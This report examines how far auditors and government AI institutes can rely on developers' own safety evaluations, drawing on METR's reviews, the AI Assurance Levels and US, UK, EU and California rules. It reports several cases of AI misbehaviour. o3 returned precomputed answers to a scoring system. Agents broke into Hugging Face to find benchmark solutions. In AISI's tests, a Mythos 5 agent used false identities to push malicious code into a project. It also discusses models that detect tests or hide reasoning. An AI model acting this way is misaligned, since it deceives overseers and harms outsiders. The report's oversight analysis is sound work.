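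According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't say which policies or what information.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they had acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies while METR investigated, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Korbak said separately that the reason he was given was the way he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, with what he understood to be senior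 support, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says it fired three employees over how they handled information, whereas Balesni believes it fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, ABC News reports. The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear, and an outsider can't tell from their accounts who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

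The three were researchers, so their dismissal isn't direct evidence about internal audit at OpenAI. But an internal auditor there would now have good reason to ask which conversations with METR are safe. The letter's authors fear that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. If so, an assessor could also learn less from internal auditors, even if OpenAI fired the three for a legitimate reason.

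A developer could reduce this doubt by having its board approve, before the audit, a written rule listing what internal auditors may show an assessor without asking a manager. The board should also have to approve the dismissal of any internal auditor who has recently dealt with outsiders. To test the rule, the assessor could ask for the working papers behind five critical findings, then check how long they take to arrive and whether anyone edited them after the request.

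External assessors may not be able to publish what internal auditors tell them, even when the auditors speak frankly. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes the finding independently. An assessor working under such terms should treat what internal auditors say mainly as a guide to evidence it can check itself.

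### Can they do this particular job?

An internal audit unit can be good at one kind of AI audit and useless at another. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the auditors check | Skills they need | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations reflect what the model can do, and whether filters work under attack | Scarce specialists in AI safety | High |
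| System | Access, logging, monitoring and incident response | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Established methods for auditing governance | Low |

An assessor should judge an internal audit unit's competence separately for each level, because audits at different levels establish different things. A system-level audit can establish that the company would notice an attack on its filter, but not how often such attacks succeed. A governance-level audit can establish that the right people approved a release, though they may have relied on a bad evaluation. An assessor could reasonably accept a unit's work on access logs while rejecting its work on biology.

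A developer that lacks specialists can hire them. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| Internal audit team | Concern about independence | Concern about expertise | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Shared with outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High |

They favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. The arrangement can change over time. The British bank Monzo, for example, moved from an outsourced team to a shared one and then to a mostly in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

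The low rating for concern about an outsourced team's independence seems too low if the developer chooses and pays the firm, particularly if the firm also sells it consulting. If a specialist firm on a shared team helps internal auditors review a biology evaluation, it shouldn't then judge that review as an outside assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors, and similar rules could cover specialists who move between the two roles.

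Qualifications are weak evidence of skill at such new work, so it would be better to watch the auditors do it. An assessor could give them an evaluation it has already run and check whether they get the same score. It could also plant faults in ten copies of evaluation files and have the auditors review them alongside some clean ones. One faulty file might record the wrong model version, and another might contain questions the model saw in training.

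If the auditors find all ten faults, the 95% lower bound on the share of such faults they would find is:

0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74, or about 74%

If the auditors find only eight of the ten planted faults, the lower bound falls to about 49%. A test with ten faults can therefore identify auditors who lack the skills for the job, but it can't prove that auditors are excellent.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones the auditors missed. If the auditors find 8 of the 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, there are probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults, so they have missed around three. This assumes the real faults are no harder to find than the planted ones. Outsiders tend to plant faults they already know about, so the true number could well be higher.

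### Plans, logs and review

To judge discipline, an assessor could first compare the audit plan with the number of auditors. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days to audit evaluations of cyberattack capabilities, 100 to audit safety filters and 80 to audit incident response. At that average, 12 safety audits a year would take about 1,120 days. Two auditors together have roughly 440 working days a year, so if they report 12 such audits, most are probably superficial.

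The audit plan should also change when the risks change. The IIA requires a risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues describe how quickly a yearly plan can become outdated. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

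For each test of a model, the auditors should record the exact version, the questions, the tools the model could use and every run, including any they discarded. Otherwise they could run an evaluation five times and report only the most reassuring score. They should also record what managers refused to show them, since auditors who couldn't read the logs can't say whether a control works. A second auditor should review these records before the report goes to the board.

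An external quality assessment of the internal audit function would help outsiders decide whether to rely on its work, but a new function may not have had one yet. If it has, outsiders should check that the assessment covered at least one safety audit, not just audits of payroll and travel expenses.

Even disciplined auditors will struggle to keep their findings current. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, which is too slow for a developer that releases a major model every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. If an eight-week review starts on the day of release, the next model will come out 54 days after the review ends. Auditors would therefore have to start reviewing each model before release, using a nearly finished version, and do a final check for later changes.

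Software can test every entry in an access log as it arrives. This practice, called continuous auditing, suits controls that change little from one model to the next, but someone still has to audit the software.

### A test of access logs

Suppose internal auditors examine every log-in made from January to March to the systems that store model weights. They compare the 9,000 log-ins with the company's approvals and find 12 that have none. The auditors report to the board, have security experience and keep good records. An assessor arrives in June.

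The assessor could rely on most of the internal auditors' 9,000 matches between log-ins and approvals. Theft of model weights is a serious risk, but matching a log-in to an approval takes little judgement, and the IAASB allows external auditors to use work of that kind even on significant risks. The assessor could repeat 60 of the matches, chosen at random, and accept the other 8,940 if all 60 agree with the internal auditors' results.

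The assessor should still check for itself whether the logs are complete. It could try to log in from 20 test accounts, at odd hours and by unusual routes, and see whether each attempt appears in the logs. It should also get the list of systems that hold the weights from a source outside internal audit. It needs some evidence for April to June as well, but if internal audit runs the same comparison automatically every week, the assessor could test a few recent weeks instead of all three months.

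Internal auditors who want outsiders to use their work should keep a secure copy of the logs they tested, because the originals might no longer exist when an outside assessor needs them. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes records on its normal schedule before anyone can investigate an incident. Without a copy, the assessor can check the auditors' calculations but not the evidence behind them, and should test a newer period instead.

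### A rerun of a biology evaluation

Suppose a safety team asks a new model 400 questions about dangerous biology, and the model gets 124 right, or 31%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 40%. Internal auditors then ask the model the same questions, and it scores 33%.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the two scores needn't match exactly. If the runs were independent, chance alone would keep the gap within about 6.5 percentage points 95% of the time:

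1.96 × √(2 × 0.32 × 0.68 / 400) ≈ 0.065

The true margin is narrower because both runs used the same questions, but a gap of two points is still no cause for concern.

After regrading perhaps 40 answers, the assessor could accept that the safety team reported its score honestly and that others can reproduce it. The assessor could also rely on the auditors' check that the tested model is the one customers will get. Gomez and colleagues suggest verifying this cryptographically. The auditors could do so by comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions' files. The assessor could repeat that check without knowing any biology.

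But the rerun doesn't show that the model can't do better. Suppose the model refused to answer 120 of the questions, and the internal auditors got the same score as the safety team because they repeated its mistake of marking every refusal as wrong. The model got 124 of the other 280 questions right, or 44%. If it could answer the refused questions equally well, someone who got around the refusals would have a model above the 40% limit.

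The assessor therefore has to redo the parts that need judgement. It should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with search tools and several attempts at each question, and add questions the developer hasn't seen. It also needs a biologist to decide whether the questions are hard enough. Using the auditors' rerun would save the assessor from repeating all 400 questions, but repeating them is probably the part that takes the least effort. The assessor would also need a new score once the developer releases a new model.

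### A judgement that misalignment risk is low

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Suppose a safety team concludes that the risk of serious harm from misalignment is low, because 5,000 test conversations contained no deception and the company's monitoring would catch any that occurred. Internal auditors review the argument and agree.

The assessor shouldn't rely on that agreement at all, even if the internal auditors are excellent, because deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is the kind of significant judgement that the IAASB reserves for the external auditor.

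Finding no deception in 5,000 conversations is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% upper bound on the frequency of deception is about 0.06%, so if customers have 10 million conversations a day, as many as 6,000 could involve deception. Even this bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Repeating the 5,000 conversations wouldn't show whether this model had detected that it was in a test.

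Internal auditors can still help establish some of the facts behind the judgement. Apollo plans to examine whether training encourages a model to undermine its developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when the developer's own staff use the model, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. On staff use, internal auditors could check that monitoring covers every team and that nobody has deleted flagged sessions. The assessor could use their results after repeating some of the checks. Internal auditors could also look for releases that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern, a test that Gomez and colleagues propose.

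The assessor would have to do the rest itself, including reading raw transcripts, choosing new tests and judging each assumption in the safety team's argument. It should also interview any researchers who disagreed with the conclusion, without their managers present. Internal audit's files may help identify these researchers, but the researchers are unlikely to say much if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

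## How far do private assessors of AI developers rely on company evidence?

Private assessors rely heavily on company evidence. They run some tests of their own, but what they learn about what happens inside a company comes mostly from documents, data and answers that the developer chooses to share. The nonprofit METR has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in unusual detail, so outsiders can see much of what it checked and what it accepted without checking.

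### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. An assessor at the lowest level believes most of what the company says, while an assessor at the highest level assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What it can't detect |
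|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, with some safeguards switched off; written statements from the company; a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
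| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

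To establish who can access a model's weights, an AAL-1 assessor might accept a signed statement that only 40 employees can. An AAL-2 assessor would examine a sample of the access logs and interview the people who grant access. An AAL-3 assessor could monitor the logs continuously and search any system for a forgotten backup of the weights. At AAL-4, separate teams would also check that nobody had altered the logs or the machines that produce them.

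Reliance changes most between the first two levels. An AAL-2 assessor reproduces a sample of the company's evaluations, checks that the model it examined is the one customers get, and bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence. It still assumes that the areas it didn't sample resemble the ones it did.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, though they accept that some other industries' standards wouldn't count it as an audit. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Some of them also work for METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if developers accepted the proposal.

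Each level combines a depth of access with a degree of scepticism, and a real assessment may match a level on one but not the other. For example, an assessor can spend months with highly secret data and still be unable to tell whether the company left something out.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage its work or otherwise act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

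According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR had also tested Claude models on software tasks before, but not for this review.

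Much of the rest depended on an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. For example, the company had to say whether it had trained the model to hide a capability, and whether it had ever seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

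METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account didn't differ substantially from the checklist.

One interview is a weak check. If one answer was wrong and one in ten of the relevant employees knew it, a randomly chosen interviewee would have a 10% chance of being able to reveal the error. Ten interviews would raise the chance of reaching at least one such person to about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). But volunteers aren't a random sample, and people with something awkward to report may be more or less likely to come forward.

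METR had more success when it asked Anthropic for details. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but METR would have relied on it if it had not asked again.

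METR left other answers unverified. It couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own examples of misbehaviour, but decided against it because the examples didn't match the kinds of behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

Anthropic's redactions were small, and the public report marks each one. METR judged them reasonable and found that, of the redacted material, only the computation estimates and some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to its own assessment.

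METR agreed that the risk was low, but its final review listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything down.
- METR thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised its alignment tests as tests.
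- Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complicated for the model.

An earlier draft had six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication, so the final disagreements show only part of what the review achieved.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Before the release, the company's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether a criminal could push it over OpenAI's "High" risk threshold. Because these experiments took so many resources, OpenAI asked outsiders to review them rather than repeat them.

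METR (2025) saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts came from a different model, OpenAI o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR and other reviewers then questioned the researchers. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

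The review still improved the tests. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important for deciding whether a model counted as High, and METR recommended more checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed, which presumably explains the difference. That one was a request for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured the model, but not on whether the thresholds were sensible or whether OpenAI had changed them.

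A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison covered OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent recommendation OpenAI hadn't fully met.

### The assessment of research acceleration

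METR got much deeper access a year later, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

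The data included training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. Part of the evidence was METR's own analysis of benchmark scores, which gave a figure of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Reanalysing a company's data like this can expose a badly chosen method, but if the scores were wrong, the new result would be wrong too.

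Readers can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because these details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR had to trust Anthropic about whether the data were complete, and readers also have to trust METR about the contents of the redactions, though they know roughly what was redacted.

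The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

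In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

### Would this work satisfy a financial auditor?

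Mostly not, though METR doesn't present these reviews as audits.

| | Sabotage report, 2025 | gpt-oss, 2025 | Research acceleration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the company's tests | None reported | None, by design | Reanalysis of the company's benchmark scores |
| Basis for trusting the insiders | Written answers, follow-up questions and one interview | Documents and a meeting with the researchers | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
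| Responsibility for the conclusion | METR for its review, Anthropic for the report | OpenAI; METR only gave advice | METR |
| Company's power over the published text | Review before publication; no changes | Approval; one material edit | Redaction of non-public information; most of the key evidence removed |

The first three rows reflect the IAASB's rules for using internal audit's work. But the evidence METR received came mainly from the teams that build and test the models, so a financial auditor would treat it as information from management. Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, much like METR's checklist, but international standards don't let auditors base an opinion on those statements alone.

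An assessor would have to apply the tests for an AI developer's internal audit before using Anthropic's internal review of the sabotage report in place of its own work, even if that review seems more suitable for reliance. The tests include whether the reviewers answer to the board.

METR is funded by donations, so unlike an audit firm it doesn't lose a fee if a company dislikes its conclusions, although it does accept free access and computing credits from developers. But it has less power than an audit firm. A listed company needs an audit opinion, and an auditor who can't get enough evidence can refuse to give a clean one, whereas a developer can usually release a model without any report from METR. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would at least give companies some reason to grant it.

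The terms also vary from one assessment to the next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers, which had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the text of which Anthropic could edit before publication. METR ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and earlier background information. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

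A report can be published without redactions even if the contract gives the company a veto, and can be heavily redacted even if METR had far more access. This makes sense because assessors with less access see fewer secrets that would need to be removed. Readers therefore can't judge an assessment by the assessor's access or the redactions alone.

Anthropic has since gone further, giving six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Evaluators who can look things up themselves depend less on questionnaires, but they would need to keep some independence from the company staff they see every day.

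### What does state law require?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. As signed, the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, so it has no rules on when an auditor could rely on a company's internal work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against applicable regulations, and the risks they list largely match the subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

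A law requiring audits would have to define what counts as one. If it required only an "independent assessment", a developer could commission something like the gpt-oss review, in which nobody outside the company tested the model. The law could instead borrow three rules from financial auditing: the assessor must repeat some of any tests it relies on, record why it trusts the people who ran them, and take sole responsibility for its conclusion. The law should also let the assessor disclose which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, as METR could in November.

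### Do companies act on the findings?

The public record suggests that AI companies usually don't act on evaluators' findings of significant risk, or at least don't say so. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

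A response counted only if it explicitly credited the finding. A developer that fixed a broken filter quietly, or without mentioning the evaluator, would therefore count as not responding. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing a repair can help attackers find similar flaws. The true share of ignored findings is probably below 86%, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

Governments also made little use of adverse findings. The Belfer Center found that 40 of 211 were used in policy in some way, and only one case involved binding action.

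Bank examiners, by contrast, keep a finding open until they accept the bank's fix. AI developers and their assessors could copy part of this without a new law. Their contract could give the company 30 days to answer each serious finding in writing, and let the assessor publish whether it had checked the fix. If the fix had to stay secret, the assessor could still report whether the finding was open, closed on the company's word alone, or closed after a new test.

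## Can government AI institutes rely on tests that developers run themselves?

Government AI institutes can rely on some of the tests that developers run, if they can read the raw records and repeat a sample of the tests. They shouldn't rely on a developer's judgement that its model is safe to release. But AISI and CAISI have no legal right to see the records or the models, so they can check a developer's work only as far as the developer allows.

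### What may each body demand?

This was the position in December 2026:

| Body | Access to models | Other evidence | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Voluntary | Voluntary | AISI has no penalty to impose |
| CAISI and other US agencies | Voluntary | Security incident reports, which the White House calls mandatory | The White House has announced no penalty |
| EU AI Office | It can require access to evaluate a model | It can require documents and information | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
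| State of California | None | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, and incident reports | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

AISI has often had good access without any legal power. In July 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all let AISI test their recent core models before release. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

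CAISI seems to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is what PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called the Commerce Department's testing body in November. The two are almost certainly the same body, because President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports.

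Agencies other than CAISI now lead much of the American work. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of creating a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They only have to consult the standards institute that CAISI belongs to. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

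The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a mandatory 90-day review, The Next Web reports.

The White House announced in August that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers only hacking. At the time, the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether American agencies run all the tests themselves or partly review the developers' results.

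In October the White House's AI task force declared that developers must report and fix security incidents involving their models, but it named no penalty for developers that don't (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

American agencies may soon have outside auditors' reports to read as well. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by the end of the month. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

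The EU AI Office has much stronger powers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model.

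Even so, European law starts from developer-run evaluations. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice sets out how they can show they did this properly. Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

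The code asks signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can see from five samples what the test looked like, but five are too few to tell whether it worked. If 5% of the answers had a serious grading error, there would be a 77% chance (0.95^5) that none of the five samples contained one. The office can ask for more samples.

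California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't give the state a right to test the models itself. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A government institute can't check a summary without the records behind it. However, a developer that invents a result takes a legal risk, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

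### Who gets to test first?

AISI's access depended on the American government as well as the developers. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

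Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, making it available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request seemed likely to keep these from AISI too.

The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again share models with AISI before release without upsetting the administration, but nothing in British law would prevent another such request.

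An institute that loses access still has to advise ministers. If a minister asks whether a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, AISI could wait and test the public version, but by then criminals would have it too. The public version also has its safeguards switched on, which makes it harder to measure what the model could do without them. AISI couldn't even test Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary customer. It would have to rely mainly on the developer's own results, or on an outsider's review of them, such as METR's September assessment.

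An institute most needs a developer's own evaluations when the developer withholds the model. But that developer may also withhold the logs, which would make the evaluations hardest to check. American agencies might share their own results instead, but AISI would then be relying on a classified test that it may not be able to examine, or to discuss in public.

### Why are developers' tests hard to reuse?

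A common problem is weak elicitation, where testers don't get the model to show everything it can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. A developer that gives it one attempt will report a 10% success rate. A criminal who can try 20 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better measure of the danger. Better tools or a few days of work on the prompts could raise the success rate further.

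Developers may also report selectively. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous under the developer's own policy, but each run of the evaluation has a one in five chance of scoring it below the limit. If the developer runs the evaluation five times and reports the lowest score, the chance of a passing result rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers often rerun a test when they think something went wrong, and they are more likely to think so when the result is alarming.

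The model a developer tests may not be the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its model Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard, but the ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked much lower. In a safety test, the released system could instead be more capable than the tested one, for example if the developer adds a search tool the week after the evaluation. eWeek points out that a British testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the model or also the tools and permissions that an agent uses.

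Finally, models can cheat on tests. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when told to write a faster program, instead found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the solutions to a hacking benchmark.

In its own hacking tests that month, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, in 10 of 122 runs. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. An outsider who read only five of the 122 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 65% chance of seeing none of the 10 runs. With 40 transcripts, the chance would have been less than 2%.

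Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, although a model that breaks into another company to find the answers has shown a worrying capability. A model that recognises a test is a bigger problem, because it might behave well or hide what it can do every time somebody repeats the test. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told testers that it thought they were testing it.

### Are governments better testers?

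An institute that judges developers by their competence and objectivity should meet those standards itself. AISI's July runs give mixed evidence that it does. In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

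AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. This setup was good for eliciting their capabilities but contained the agents poorly. The timing was also awkward, since the runs took place from 25 to 28 July, only a few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. However, AISI counted the unsanctioned actions and made them public, as an outsider would want a disciplined tester to do.

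Private testers made similar mistakes. The security firm Irregular misconfigured a test of a Meta model, and the model then reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service. The incidents weaken the assumption that a government test is automatically more trustworthy than a company's, though they don't show that governments are worse at testing.

A developer deciding whether to give AISI an unreleased model could reasonably ask what has changed since July, including whether AISI now blocks all connections except those on an approved list, whether a person can stop a run immediately, and whether someone outside the testing team has tried to break out of the test environment. AISI could answer by letting an outside expert watch a test, much as an assessor might watch a developer's internal auditors.

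The objectivity of government testers is also a concern. PBS News reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Testers who worry about the White House's reaction may soften a finding about an important American company, or exaggerate one about a company the administration dislikes.

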